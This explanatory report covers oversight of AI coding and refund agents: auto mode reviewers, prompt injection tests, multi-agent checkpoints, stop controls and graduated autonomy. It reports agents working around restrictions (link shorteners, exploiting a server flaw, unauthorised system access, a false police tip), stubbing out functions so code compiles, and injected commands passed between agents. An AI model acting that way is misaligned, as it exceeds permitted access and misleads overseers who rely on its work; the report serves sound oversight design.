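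Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm, meaning damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, occurred without an explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

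These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic didn't report in its announcement how often each kind of session was flagged. If, to take invented figures, the safety systems flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, the published rates would mean 63 seriously harmful manual sessions and 72 in auto mode. Auto mode would then have slightly more seriously harmful sessions per 100,000, despite its lower percentage. With the real flagging rates, it could just as well have fewer.

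Users also chose their own mode in those months. Someone working on a live database may have kept manual approval because the work was risky, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Many users had written standing permissions, so some of the harmful actions in manual sessions may have run without anyone reviewing them. The comparison is some evidence that auto mode wasn't causing many serious accidents, but it can't show that switching to auto mode cuts harm by more than half.

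Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This seems to be mostly due to the models themselves, since attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks switched off. Safeguards made a larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, though the sandbox may have contributed to the difference. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

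Anthropic strengthened auto mode after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Attacks Anthropic had never seen still succeeded in a later round of testing.

### From an option to the default

Auto mode began on 24 March 2026 as a research preview that customers on the Team plan could switch on. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. In May, Anthropic extended the preview to the Pro plan for individuals. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By September, *Choose a permission mode* no longer listed isolation as necessary, although it still described a sandbox as useful extra protection.

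In September, enterprise customers' Claude Code sessions still started with manual approval. By late November, current versions started in auto mode on every plan in the terminal and in VS Code, a popular code editor. Anthropic also announced on 22 October that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week. Automated review is therefore spreading beyond programmers, but nearly all published tests of it concern coding.

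A company may now be using an automated reviewer without anyone having decided to. Anyone assessing a deployment should check which mode new sessions start in, and whether an administrator has set a different default or turned auto mode off.

### Willison's doubts

In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, published the day auto mode launched, Willison (2026) objected to relying on a language model to protect against prompt injection, because the model isn't deterministic and could allow an action one time and block it the next. He also pointed out that the default rules let an agent install the outside software packages a project already lists, even if an attacker has tampered with one. He preferred a sandbox that puts fixed limits on access to files and network connections.

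By August, Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he noted that 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study had still passed, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He planned to focus on keeping harmful tools and data away from agents. This approach makes sense whatever the true miss rate is, because a limit on access still works when the reviewer makes a mistake. A company can combine the two, since Claude Code's sandbox works alongside auto mode.

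### Why an independent test found an 81% miss rate

The first independent test gave a much worse result than Anthropic's. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests with a clear goal but unclear limits. The tasks included deleting old files, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing branches. Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that went too far.

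Part of the gap comes from actions that auto mode doesn't review. It freely allows edits inside the project folder, which made up 36.8% of all the changes. When the command an agent expected to use wasn't available, the agent often got the same result by editing a file. Among the 160 actions that reached the reviewing model, the miss rate was still 70.3%, and the model blocked 31.9% of the permitted actions.

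The rest of the gap comes mainly from the choice of cases.

| Test | Actions that auto mode should have blocked | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real actions that an employee had refused or someone had later flagged | 17% |
| Anthropic, August | Clearly dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Ji and colleagues, April | Actions that went too far after a deliberately ambiguous request | 81%, or 70% of those it reviewed |

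People had already noticed every action in Anthropic's March sample, so those cases may have been unusually easy to notice. Ji and colleagues chose cases where it was unclear how far the user's permission went. They don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's, because the two tests measure different work.

In a second study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain why the ambiguous cases were so hard. They gave the same 128 requests to newer versions of three products. Among the overreaching actions that reached a reviewer, Claude Code missed 13 of 24 (54%), Codex 78 of 84 (93%) and Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent, 28 of 35 (80%). None of the three blocked overreaching actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

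But 132 of the 143 overreaching actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this. A careful person given only that request would have had to guess or ask.

Yang and colleagues then added a statement to each request describing which items the agent could change. On the same actions, the miss rate fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and between 20% and 26% for Codex. The reviewers blocked only 2% to 3% of the permitted actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no overreaching actions in 384 runs.

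Using a stronger reviewing model helped much less. Codex and Qwen Code had slightly more misses with one. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because the model refused to run the slower check and Claude Code blocks any action that doesn't receive a verdict.

The tests therefore measure two different abilities, recognising an obvious danger and guessing a limit that nobody has stated. The 81% figure is a poor predictor of results in ordinary work because the requests were ambiguous on purpose. But people do give agents vague instructions, and the lower figures don't show how well auto mode handles those. The improvement would probably be smaller with a busy user, who might forget something, because the statements added in the test came from the answer key and were complete.

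### What is left for people

Someone still has to write the rules, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest that writing them matters more than the choice of reviewing model. At the refund shop, "refund the late orders" is vague, while "refund only European orders with an open claim that arrived after the promised date" gives both the agent and its reviewer specific conditions to check. The reviewer also needs the facts to check them. In a common test procedure, reviewers with clear limits missed 60% of wrongly cancelled jobs without tool results and 4% with them. A shop that built its own reviewer would have to give it the delivery dates and the branch from the order record.

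The rules should also state that an unauthorised action stays unauthorised even when it looks minor. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs, the Codex reviewer rated 30 overreaching actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk. It approved 16 of them, nearly always commenting that the damage would be small or reversible.

Auto mode follows a limit that a user states in conversation, such as "don't publish anything yet", but it can lose the limit when the software shortens a long conversation. A rule in the settings that forbids the action stays in place, so the shop should keep its $100 check in the payment software even if it adds an automated reviewer. The shop can also test a reviewer with the same planted errors it uses for its employees and compare the catch rates before relying on it.

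People also decide escalations, the cases that the reviewer keeps blocking or that a rule reserves for a person. There are far fewer escalations than there were approval prompts, so someone has time to read them, although many will be false alarms. In Claude Code, a user who wants to clear a block has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers only that action. The shop's manager could likewise approve "a second refund of $40 on order 20931" rather than tell the agent that second refunds are fine. If the same harmless action keeps getting blocked, the manager should correct the rule or supply the missing information instead of approving the action every time.

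High-stakes changes should still go to a person. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it continued to recommend human review of high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of case studies published by Anthropic, reports that some of the company's keenest customers already do this. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks every tool call by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

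People would also continue to handle the shop's large refunds and its refusals. European law gives some customers the right to request human intervention, and a second model's agreement to a refusal doesn't count as that.

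## Overseeing groups of agents that pursue a goal

An automated reviewer judges one action at a time, like an employee who answers approval prompts. When the refund shop gives several agents the goal of clearing its backlog, someone also has to judge the combined effect of their actions. Suppose the shop has 400 open claims and an orchestrator divides the work among three agents: one settles claims, one reads complaints to find their causes, and one writes to the courier. At six tool calls per claim, the first agent alone makes 2,400 calls. Reviewing each call for thirty seconds would take an employee twenty hours, and the employee might still not notice that the agents had begun to interpret the returns policy more strictly.

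### Why approving each step breaks down

Small error rates add up over a long run. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one error in 50 steps is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Over 500 steps, it is more than 99%.

Requiring approval for every step prevents only the errors that the approver catches. If employees stop 60% of errors, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.4%, and the chance of at least one error in 50 steps falls to 18%. If they stop only 13.6%, the catch rate in Anthropic's tester study, that chance falls only to about 35%.

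In practice, steps aren't independent. An agent may notice that a call has failed and try again, so a long run can be safer than this calculation suggests. But an early mistake can also spread. If the complaints agent wrongly decides that a jacket runs small, the new size chart will be wrong, and so will every reply that relies on it. An employee who checks those replies against the chart won't notice the mistake.

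Agents that work in parallel can also interfere with each other. One may refund a lost parcel while another arranges for the courier to send a replacement. Each action is reasonable on its own, but the two approval prompts might go to different employees.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) think, in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, that the problem would remain even if reviewers never got tired. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's email, which brings in dozens of items an hour. If she approves every message, she is back to doing her own email. If she only looks at overall patterns afterwards, she may learn how many meetings the agent declined but miss that it offended a collaborator. Some harms also become visible only after many small actions, when it is too late to prevent them.

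### How long agents can work

Agents are also taking on longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and METR estimates that it doubles about every 3.6 months.

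A model with a 27-hour time horizon fails half the time on tasks that take a person 27 hours, and it may finish them much faster than a person would. The horizon therefore doesn't show how long a company can safely leave an agent alone. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against reading it that way and add that benchmark tasks are cleaner than ordinary work.

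The exact horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. This changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that applied to the 27-hour figure, the true value could be between 12 and 62 hours.

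Horizons may be much shorter in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's trend with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Even so, agents may do a great deal between two checks. How far apart the checks should be depends on what the agents could damage in the meantime.

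### A written goal with limits

Baum and colleagues propose doing most of the oversight before and after the run, which they call anticipatory oversight. Before the agents start, the person responsible writes down rules, values and the conditions under which the agents must hand over to a person. The agents plan and act within those rules. Afterwards, the person inspects the logs and the agents' reasons, and improves the rules for the next run. An employee must still approve some actions during the run if they meet a condition such as "any refund above $100".

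The approach builds on Sheridan's work on automation, which divided a supervisor's job into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. Monitoring becomes harder as machines do more, so supervisors have to exert more of their influence through planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

Managers already delegate to people this way, but they can leave much unsaid. A new employee learns from colleagues that the shop would rather lose $40 than cheat a customer, and the manager can ask whether she understands why. Baum and colleagues argue that agents have no reliable equivalent, so people have to write such purposes down. They cite a self-driving car that brakes, merges and yields correctly but ignores its driver's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. An agent could likewise apply every clause of the returns policy and still defeat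 its purpose.

"Clear the backlog and reduce its causes" leaves too much open, since the agents could reduce refunds by making them harder to get. A better version might be:

> Goal: Reach a correct decision on every claim opened before 1 December, under the current returns policy. Propose changes that would prevent justified complaints.
>
> Does not count as success: Fewer refunds because customers gave up or could not find the form.
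>
> Limits: Do not change the website, the refund form or the policy. Write only to the customer on the order and the courier's claims desk.
>
> Budget: $2,000 a day in unsupervised refunds across all agents, $60 a day for the models, and no more than three agents besides the orchestrator.
>
> Stop and ask: When the policy is unclear, two records conflict, or a limit prevents a correct decision.
>
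> Finished: When every claim is paid, refused by an employee or waiting for a named person.

Software should enforce as many of these lines as possible. The payment system needs to keep one running total for all three agents, because separate $2,000 caps would let them pay out $6,000 a day. The line about what doesn't count as success is harder for software to enforce, so a person has to check it by looking at what happened to customers.

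Nobody can foresee everything that such a document should cover. Baum and colleagues discuss the risk that it will create an illusion of control, though their argument is philosophical, not experimental. They propose revising incomplete rules continually, which works only if someone inspects the agents' run soon enough to learn from it.

### Plans, checkpoints and batches

The orchestrator turns the goal into a plan, which the manager should approve before the other agents start. The plan should state what each agent will do, which tools it will use and how it will decide a task is complete. The manager's approval covers only that version. If the orchestrator later wants to add an agent or a new kind of action, the program should hold that part of the work until the manager has seen the change. In a swarm, which may have no written plan, the shop would have to rely more on the limits it sets.

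Checkpoints work better when based on the amount of work done or money paid out than on the time of day, because agents can settle many claims in an hour. The shop could pause the claims agent for review after its first 20 decisions, again after 100, and whenever refunds reach the daily cap. Other agents can continue if their work doesn't depend on the reviewer's answer.

At each checkpoint, an employee reviews the decisions as a batch. The program should group them by outcome and reason, so that twelve refusals based on the same clause appear together.

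### Watching the run

Between checkpoints, software can monitor for unusual behaviour and alert an employee when a measure crosses a threshold. The shop could track refusals, total payments, repeated failures and attempts to use tools outside the plan.

An alert threshold needs to be applied to enough cases. Suppose employees used to refuse 10% of claims, and an alert is triggered when agents refuse at least 20%. If agents refused claims at the same rate as employees did, they would refuse 20 or more of 100 claims only about once in 500 times, so an alert would be worth investigating. With only 20 claims, they would refuse 4 or more by chance about 13% of the time, so the same threshold would produce many false alarms.

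Basing alerts on payment and order records is safer than basing them on the agents' own explanations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. It says other monitoring methods can't yet fully replace reading a model's visible reasoning. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of task models can complete without writing out any reasoning has doubled roughly every year.

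An agent's written reasoning is still worth keeping because it may reveal a misunderstanding that the payments don't. But a monitor that relies on that reasoning could miss more problems as models improve, while the daily cap works whether or not an agent explains itself.

Sampled audits cover the small refunds that trigger no alert, but a small random sample can miss rare errors. If one refund in 100 is wrong, a random sample of 50 has only about a 39% chance of including a wrong one, and a 95% chance takes a sample of about 300. The shop should therefore also check a targeted sample, such as refunds to customers with two payments.

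### How many agents one person can watch

Each alert takes time, which limits how many agents one person can watch. If *N* agents each raise *a* alerts an hour and each alert takes *m* minutes, the person needs *N* × *a* × *m* minutes of every hour to handle them. With two alerts per agent per hour at three minutes each, each agent takes six minutes of the person's time every hour.

| Agents | Work per hour | Share of one person's time | Average wait before someone looks |
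|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 minutes | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 7 | 42 minutes | 70% | 7 minutes |
| 9 | 54 minutes | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 10 | 60 minutes | 100% | Keeps growing |
| 20 | 120 minutes | 200% | Keeps growing |

The waits come from the simplest queueing formula, which assumes that alerts arrive at random and that some take much longer than others. The waits rise steeply because a person who is busy 90% of the time has little time to catch up after several alerts arrive together. Seven agents is therefore a more realistic limit than ten, and even that leaves the employee only 18 minutes an hour for audits, breaks and everything else.

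In the worst hours, the shop will also get many more alerts than average. Zhu and Cai list correlated failure among the drawbacks of using several agents. If the courier's tracking system goes down, every agent that depends on it may raise an alert within minutes. The shop should combine alerts with the same cause into one, and have the agents leave the affected claims open until someone has dealt with that alert.

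For one person to watch 20 agents at the 70% level, each agent could raise only 0.7 alerts an hour instead of two. The shop could reduce alerts by correcting an unclear rule that keeps causing them. It could also raise the alert thresholds, but that might hide real problems. If each agent still raises two alerts an hour, the shop needs three people. The two alerts and three minutes are only examples, so a deployer should measure its own figures during a trial with one or two agents.

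### When one agent instructs another

When an orchestrator delegates work to a sub-agent, its instruction usually looks like a user's request, so the sub-agent can take it for the user's wish. Suppose the manager has approved a plan to "settle the late-delivery claims". The orchestrator then tells the claims agent to "refund all 30 late-delivery claims in full", although the policy promises to refund only the delivery fee. The claims agent can't tell from this message that the manager never agreed to full refunds.

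An automated reviewer can make the same mistake if it treats the orchestrator's message as the user's permission. The instruction may not even have originated with the orchestrator. If a customer hides a command in a complaint, the complaints agent might include it in a summary, and the orchestrator might then pass it on as a task.

Two common technical standards are the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, and Agent2Agent, through which agents exchange tasks. Zhu and Cai conclude that both make systems easier to connect but don't establish that delegation is trustworthy.

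The shop's program should therefore check each hand-over before the sub-agent starts. It can attach the manager's original goal and limits to the task, so that the sub-agent and any reviewer can compare the task with them. In this example, a reviewer that could see the policy might notice that "in full" went beyond it. The program should also give the sub-agent only the permissions the task needs, and never more than the manager granted to the orchestrator. If a sub-agent needs approval, the request should go to an employee, because the orchestrator can't grant permission it doesn't have.

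The program should run a second check when the sub-agent returns its report, because a sub-agent that received a proper task may have read something misleading while doing it. The program should compare the report with the payment system and check whether the sub-agent took any actions outside the task. The orchestrator should treat the returned text as information and not follow instructions in it, such as "now raise the limit to $500".

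Agreement between agents is weak evidence that they are right if they share a model or rely on the same records.

### Who answers for the chain

When several agents contribute to a wrong refusal, each person involved can blame someone else's part of the system. Baum and colleagues give the main responsibility to the principal, the person on whose behalf the agents act. The principal must set the rules carefully beforehand. If harm follows, the principal owes the people affected an explanation, even without being at fault, because the principal could have taken precautions earlier. This duty to give reasons, which Baum and colleagues call strict moral answerability, doesn't determine who is to blame or who must pay.

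They also distinguish four kinds of failure, which help to show where an investigation should start. In the shop, they might look like this:

| Failure | Example | Who should explain it first |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The written goal didn't forbid changes to the refund form | The manager |
| Translation | The $2,000 cap applies to each agent separately | Whoever configured the software |
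| Compliance | An agent splits a $180 refund into two smaller payments | The manager and the agent's supplier |
| Inspection | The logs show the split payments, but nobody reads them for a month | The person assigned to audit them |

Holding the principal answerable is fair only if the principal could have taken precautions. An employee whose head office fixes every setting could not, so head office should be answerable instead. The shop also needs to give customers a way to complain to a person, because they never agreed to the agents' rules and are harmed when a rule is wrong.

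### Stopping and undoing

A stop control has to be somewhere the agents can't change it. The shop could put it in the payment provider's account, with a login that only employees have. The logs, the spending caps and the saved copies needed for recovery also have to be where the agents can't change them.

The order of steps matters when stopping a group of agents. An employee should first withdraw the keys that allow payments and messages, which prevents new harm immediately. She then stops the orchestrator, which might otherwise restart the agents she shuts down. Finally, she stops the sub-agents and cancels any pending payments or tasks. The shop should practise this before launch so that the manager knows how long it takes and whether money still leaves the account, for example, two minutes after the stop.

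Being able to pause one agent also helps. If the only control stops all the agents, an employee may hesitate to use it for a problem that affects only the courier emails.

Restoring an old copy can erase another agent's later work, so the shop should record each change separately, along with which agent made it and for which task. An employee can then reverse one agent's changes to order records without undoing the rest. The shop still needs to set firm limits on payments and emails beforehand.

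Agents should also treat an unfinished task as an acceptable result. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that Microsoft has drafted a similar rule for its own models. The draft requires them to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when the article was published, but it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

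The refund agent already leaves a $180 claim open when nobody is there to approve it. The manager can support this by counting such claims as "stopped at a limit" rather than as failures. If the shop ranks agent set-ups only by how many claims they close, it will tend to choose one that finds ways around its limits.

### Sixty-four agents and one engineer

In May 2026, one engineer, Jarred Sumner, supervised a group of agents that rewrote Bun, a tool he created for running JavaScript programs, in 11 days. The agents used Anthropic's Claude to move about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, so his account isn't independent.

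At their peak, about 64 agents wrote around 1,300 lines of code a minute, more than 20 times as many as a person reading one line per second could read. Instead of trying to read it all, Sumner put most of his effort into the process that produced and checked the code.

Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how Zig patterns should translate into Rust, which produced a written guide. Agents wrote a second document on how the program should manage memory, other agents criticised both documents, and Sumner read them himself. He then tried the process on 3 of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent translated the code, two others looked for errors, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewing agents worked separately from the translating agent, saw only its changes and not its reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong.

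The trial didn't reveal every problem. About two minutes into the full run, agents that shared a copy of the code began running commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted changes, including each other's. Sumner changed the instructions to forbid those commands and later split the agents among four separate copies of the code.

The agents also misread a goal. When asked to get the code to compile, or turn into a program the computer could run, they replaced some troublesome functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify other workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed such a comment, and the problem stopped within hours. When heavy tests threatened to overload the machine, he decided that instructions weren't enough and used the operating system to limit each test's memory and processor use. The machine still ran out of disk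 space and crashed several times.

The most important check was Bun's existing test suite, with more than a million individual checks. It was written in a third language, TypeScript, so it could test both the old and new versions. Before accepting the new code, Sumner required every test to pass on every supported system, with none deleted or skipped. He confirmed himself that the tests were running, tried the program by hand, and compared much of the Rust code with the original. He also checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences. Even after these checks, he accepted the code into the project without releasing it as a finished version.

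Some errors still got through, and Bun has since fixed 19 known regressions (things that worked before the rewrite and then broke). In one, an instruction ran in test builds but disappeared from release builds, the versions that users would receive. In another, an agent had left a placeholder number in the code, which cut the file names the program could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Sumner puts the model cost at $165,000 and thinks the work would otherwise have taken three engineers a year.

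The project had advantages that most goals lack: an old version to copy, a detailed test of success that the agents hadn't written for the project, and a way to keep mistakes away from users. The shop has no test suite for fair refund decisions, but it can make a small one. It could take 100 old claims that employees decided carefully, hide the decisions and see whether the agents reach the same ones. An experienced employee should examine each difference, since some of the old decisions may be wrong.

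### A false tip and a two-month delay

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what can happen when nobody notices an agent's actions in time. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and reached data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to bypass the limits of its web tool, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

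In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported the case in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). The tip was marked as spam, but nobody detected and reported what had happened for two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

The harm was small this time, but a two-month delay would be serious for a system that repeats its mistakes. An agent that wrongly refused five refunds a day would wrongly refuse about 300 in two months. A rule that held every form submission to an outside website could have stopped the tip, and an alert for each one could have revealed it the same day. After finding these cases, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

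An audit can miss an incident if it leaves out the relevant records, as happened in an earlier investigation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers evaluations in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations that it believed could have had internet access, and found three incidents. The search left out a set of transcripts from evaluations that also turned out to have had access. A fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August, when staff were gathering records to share with METR.

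Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The fourth incident wasn't in the first set, so a larger random sample from that set could not have found it. The shop's auditor should therefore start from the payment provider's list of refunds rather than the agents' record of claims. Someone should also test from inside the agents' environment what the agents can reach, regardless of the settings.

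### Running the refund backlog

With these controls in place, the shop can test the agents on its 100 old claims and then start on the 400 open ones. Suppose the agents propose to pay 300 of the open claims without an employee's approval, at an average of $50. Another 40 claims are above $100, and the agents propose to refuse the remaining 60. An employee who spends three minutes on each large refund and refusal will need five hours to review them. The small refunds total $15,000, which will take eight days to pay under the $2,000 daily cap unless an employee approves extra batches.

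After the first 20 decisions, the claims agent stops at its checkpoint. The refusal rate is normal and no alert has gone off. But the batch view shows four claims closed as "withdrawn", all from customers who hadn't answered a question within 24 hours. The orchestrator had told the claims agent to close inactive claims, which made the backlog shorter. The software hadn't counted these as refusals, so no employee had seen them.

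The employee pauses the claims agent and reopens the four claims. The complaints agent can keep running because it only reads. The manager adds a rule that closing a claim without payment counts as a refusal, whatever the system calls it. A developer builds the rule into the claims software. When the agent resumes, a customer who takes three days to find a receipt still has an open claim.

The manager also has to check that the agents are pursuing the remaining goal, preventing justified complaints, and not just suppressing complaints. If claims fall by a third the following month, she may not be able to tell from the agents' logs whether the jackets fit better or customers have given up asking for refunds. She can try the refund form herself and write to a few customers who opened it but never sent it.

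## When to loosen or tighten oversight

The shop's manager set the $100 limit before the refund agent had paid anyone. After a few months, she can use payment records, audits and reviewer tests to decide whether to raise or lower it. Graduated autonomy means starting a system under close supervision and giving it more freedom as its record grows. The six cyber agencies similarly recommend that organisations begin with low-risk tasks.

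### From shadow running to sampled audits

The safest way to start is shadow running, in which the agent proposes a decision on each real claim but none of its proposals take effect. Employees decide the same claims without seeing the proposals, and someone compares the two sets of decisions. The shop should be able to explain every disagreement before moving on, because a single agreement rate mixes trivial differences with serious ones. If the agent and the employees disagree on four claims in a hundred, the agent may have offered $63 instead of $64 on each, or it may have proposed paying four strangers.

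Next, the agent acts, but an employee approves every case. The shop learns how often employees correct or refuse a request. It also needs to plant errors and measure what share of them employees catch.

The agent can then act alone, and an employee reviews every case afterwards. Mistakes now reach customers, so the shop should allow this only for actions whose harm it can tolerate or repair, and only after testing the control that stops the agent. The review also has to come soon enough to prevent the same mistake from happening again.

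Finally, employees audit only a sample. By then the shop should have reviewed enough cases to estimate how high the error rate could plausibly be, and it should have another way to learn of errors outside the sample, such as customer complaints.

Refusals should never go through all of this. They stay with an employee however good the agent's record is.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 follows most of this sequence. An AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults who haven't visited a doctor. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face, and the system chooses from preapproved topical treatments. It doesn't treat severe acne.

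For the first 100 patients, physicians approve each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample.

Accounts differ on how physician review loosens during the Utah pilot. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician approving prescriptions at the start, then daily reviews, then a weekly check of a sample. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company's blog post, describes two physicians independently approving each prescription, then reviews at least weekly, then a monthly check of 10% of prescriptions. Physicians also review every case with a side effect or an escalation. A second independent physician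 makes the early approvals a stronger check, but a monthly sample could let a fault go unnoticed for weeks.

ABC News reports that the company can move to the next stage only if it has 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The approval stage lasts at least four weeks, and the stage of full review afterwards lasts at least eight. These minimums are sensible because 100 people could sign up in a day, before side effects had time to appear.

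The agreement target is less demanding than it looks. Nolla says clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations before the launch, so the system could get slightly worse and still meet the target. If physicians disagree with 5 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. Physicians can also agree with a wrong prescription.

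A system can also easily meet the requirement of no serious adverse events by luck at first. A system that seriously harmed one patient in 100 would have about a 37% chance of causing no serious harm in its first 100 patients, and less than a 1% chance in its first 500.

Once physicians check only a sample, they will miss most isolated errors. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions and five are harmful. A random 10% sample would miss all five about 59% of the time, so the pilot depends heavily on patients reporting problems.

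An earlier Utah pilot, in which a company called Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, instead counts the record separately for each class of drug. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in a class before the system can renew drugs in that class without a physician. Reviewers then sample about 10%. Counting by class is a good idea, because a clean record with blood pressure tablets is poor evidence that the system will handle diabetes drugs well.

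Doctronic said its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026), but objections remained. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) answers a letter of concern signed by 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that software is not a licensed professional and shouldn't refill prescriptions autonomously. Even an error-free record couldn't answer that objection, because it concerns who may prescribe rather than how often the system is wrong.

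### The rule of three

Earlier, 100 refunds without an error still left a possible error rate of almost 3%. That figure comes from a simple formula. Suppose each case has the same chance *p* of a harmful error and the cases are independent. The chance of *n* cases in a row without an error is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

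(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

In Utah, the true rate of harmful errors could therefore still be as high as 3% after 100 patients without one, and 0.6% after 500. To show that an error happens less than once in 10,000 cases, the refund shop would need 30,000 cases without one, which would take more than a year and a half at 50 refunds a day. If an error that rare could ruin the shop, waiting for a good record isn't practical, and the shop should not let the agent take the action.

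The record is still useful after a single error. One harmful error in 500 cases raises the upper limit on the harmful error rate from 0.6% to about 0.95%. The cause of the error may matter more than the new limit, since an agent that misread one clause will misread it again.

### Why a clean record can mislead

The formula assumes someone notices every harmful error. If reviewers catch only a share *d* of them, a clean record gives an upper limit of about 3/(*n* × *d*). The table uses two catch rates from earlier sections, the 60% in the shop's example and the 13.6% in Anthropic's tester study.

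| Cases with no error found | Reviewers catch every error | They catch 60% | They catch 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 5% | 22% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2% | 8.8% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1% | 4.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 2.2% |

Even a careful reviewer misses some errors. A patient whose rash was mistaken for acne may throw the cream away and never tell anyone, and a customer who receives $20 too much is unlikely to report it.

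The cases can also change. If 400 of the agent's 500 clean refunds came from one faulty batch of jackets, only 100 are evidence about the shop's other products, and the upper limit for claims on those products is 3%. After Christmas the shop may get many more returned gifts, whose senders and recipients have different names and addresses.

Repeated attempts distort the record too. An agent with a true error rate of 2% has about a 13% chance of handling 100 cases without an error. If the shop tries it on five separate batches of that size and counts only the best one, the agent has about an even chance of producing a clean batch even if it hasn't improved. The shop should keep the failed batches in the record and note what it changed after each one.

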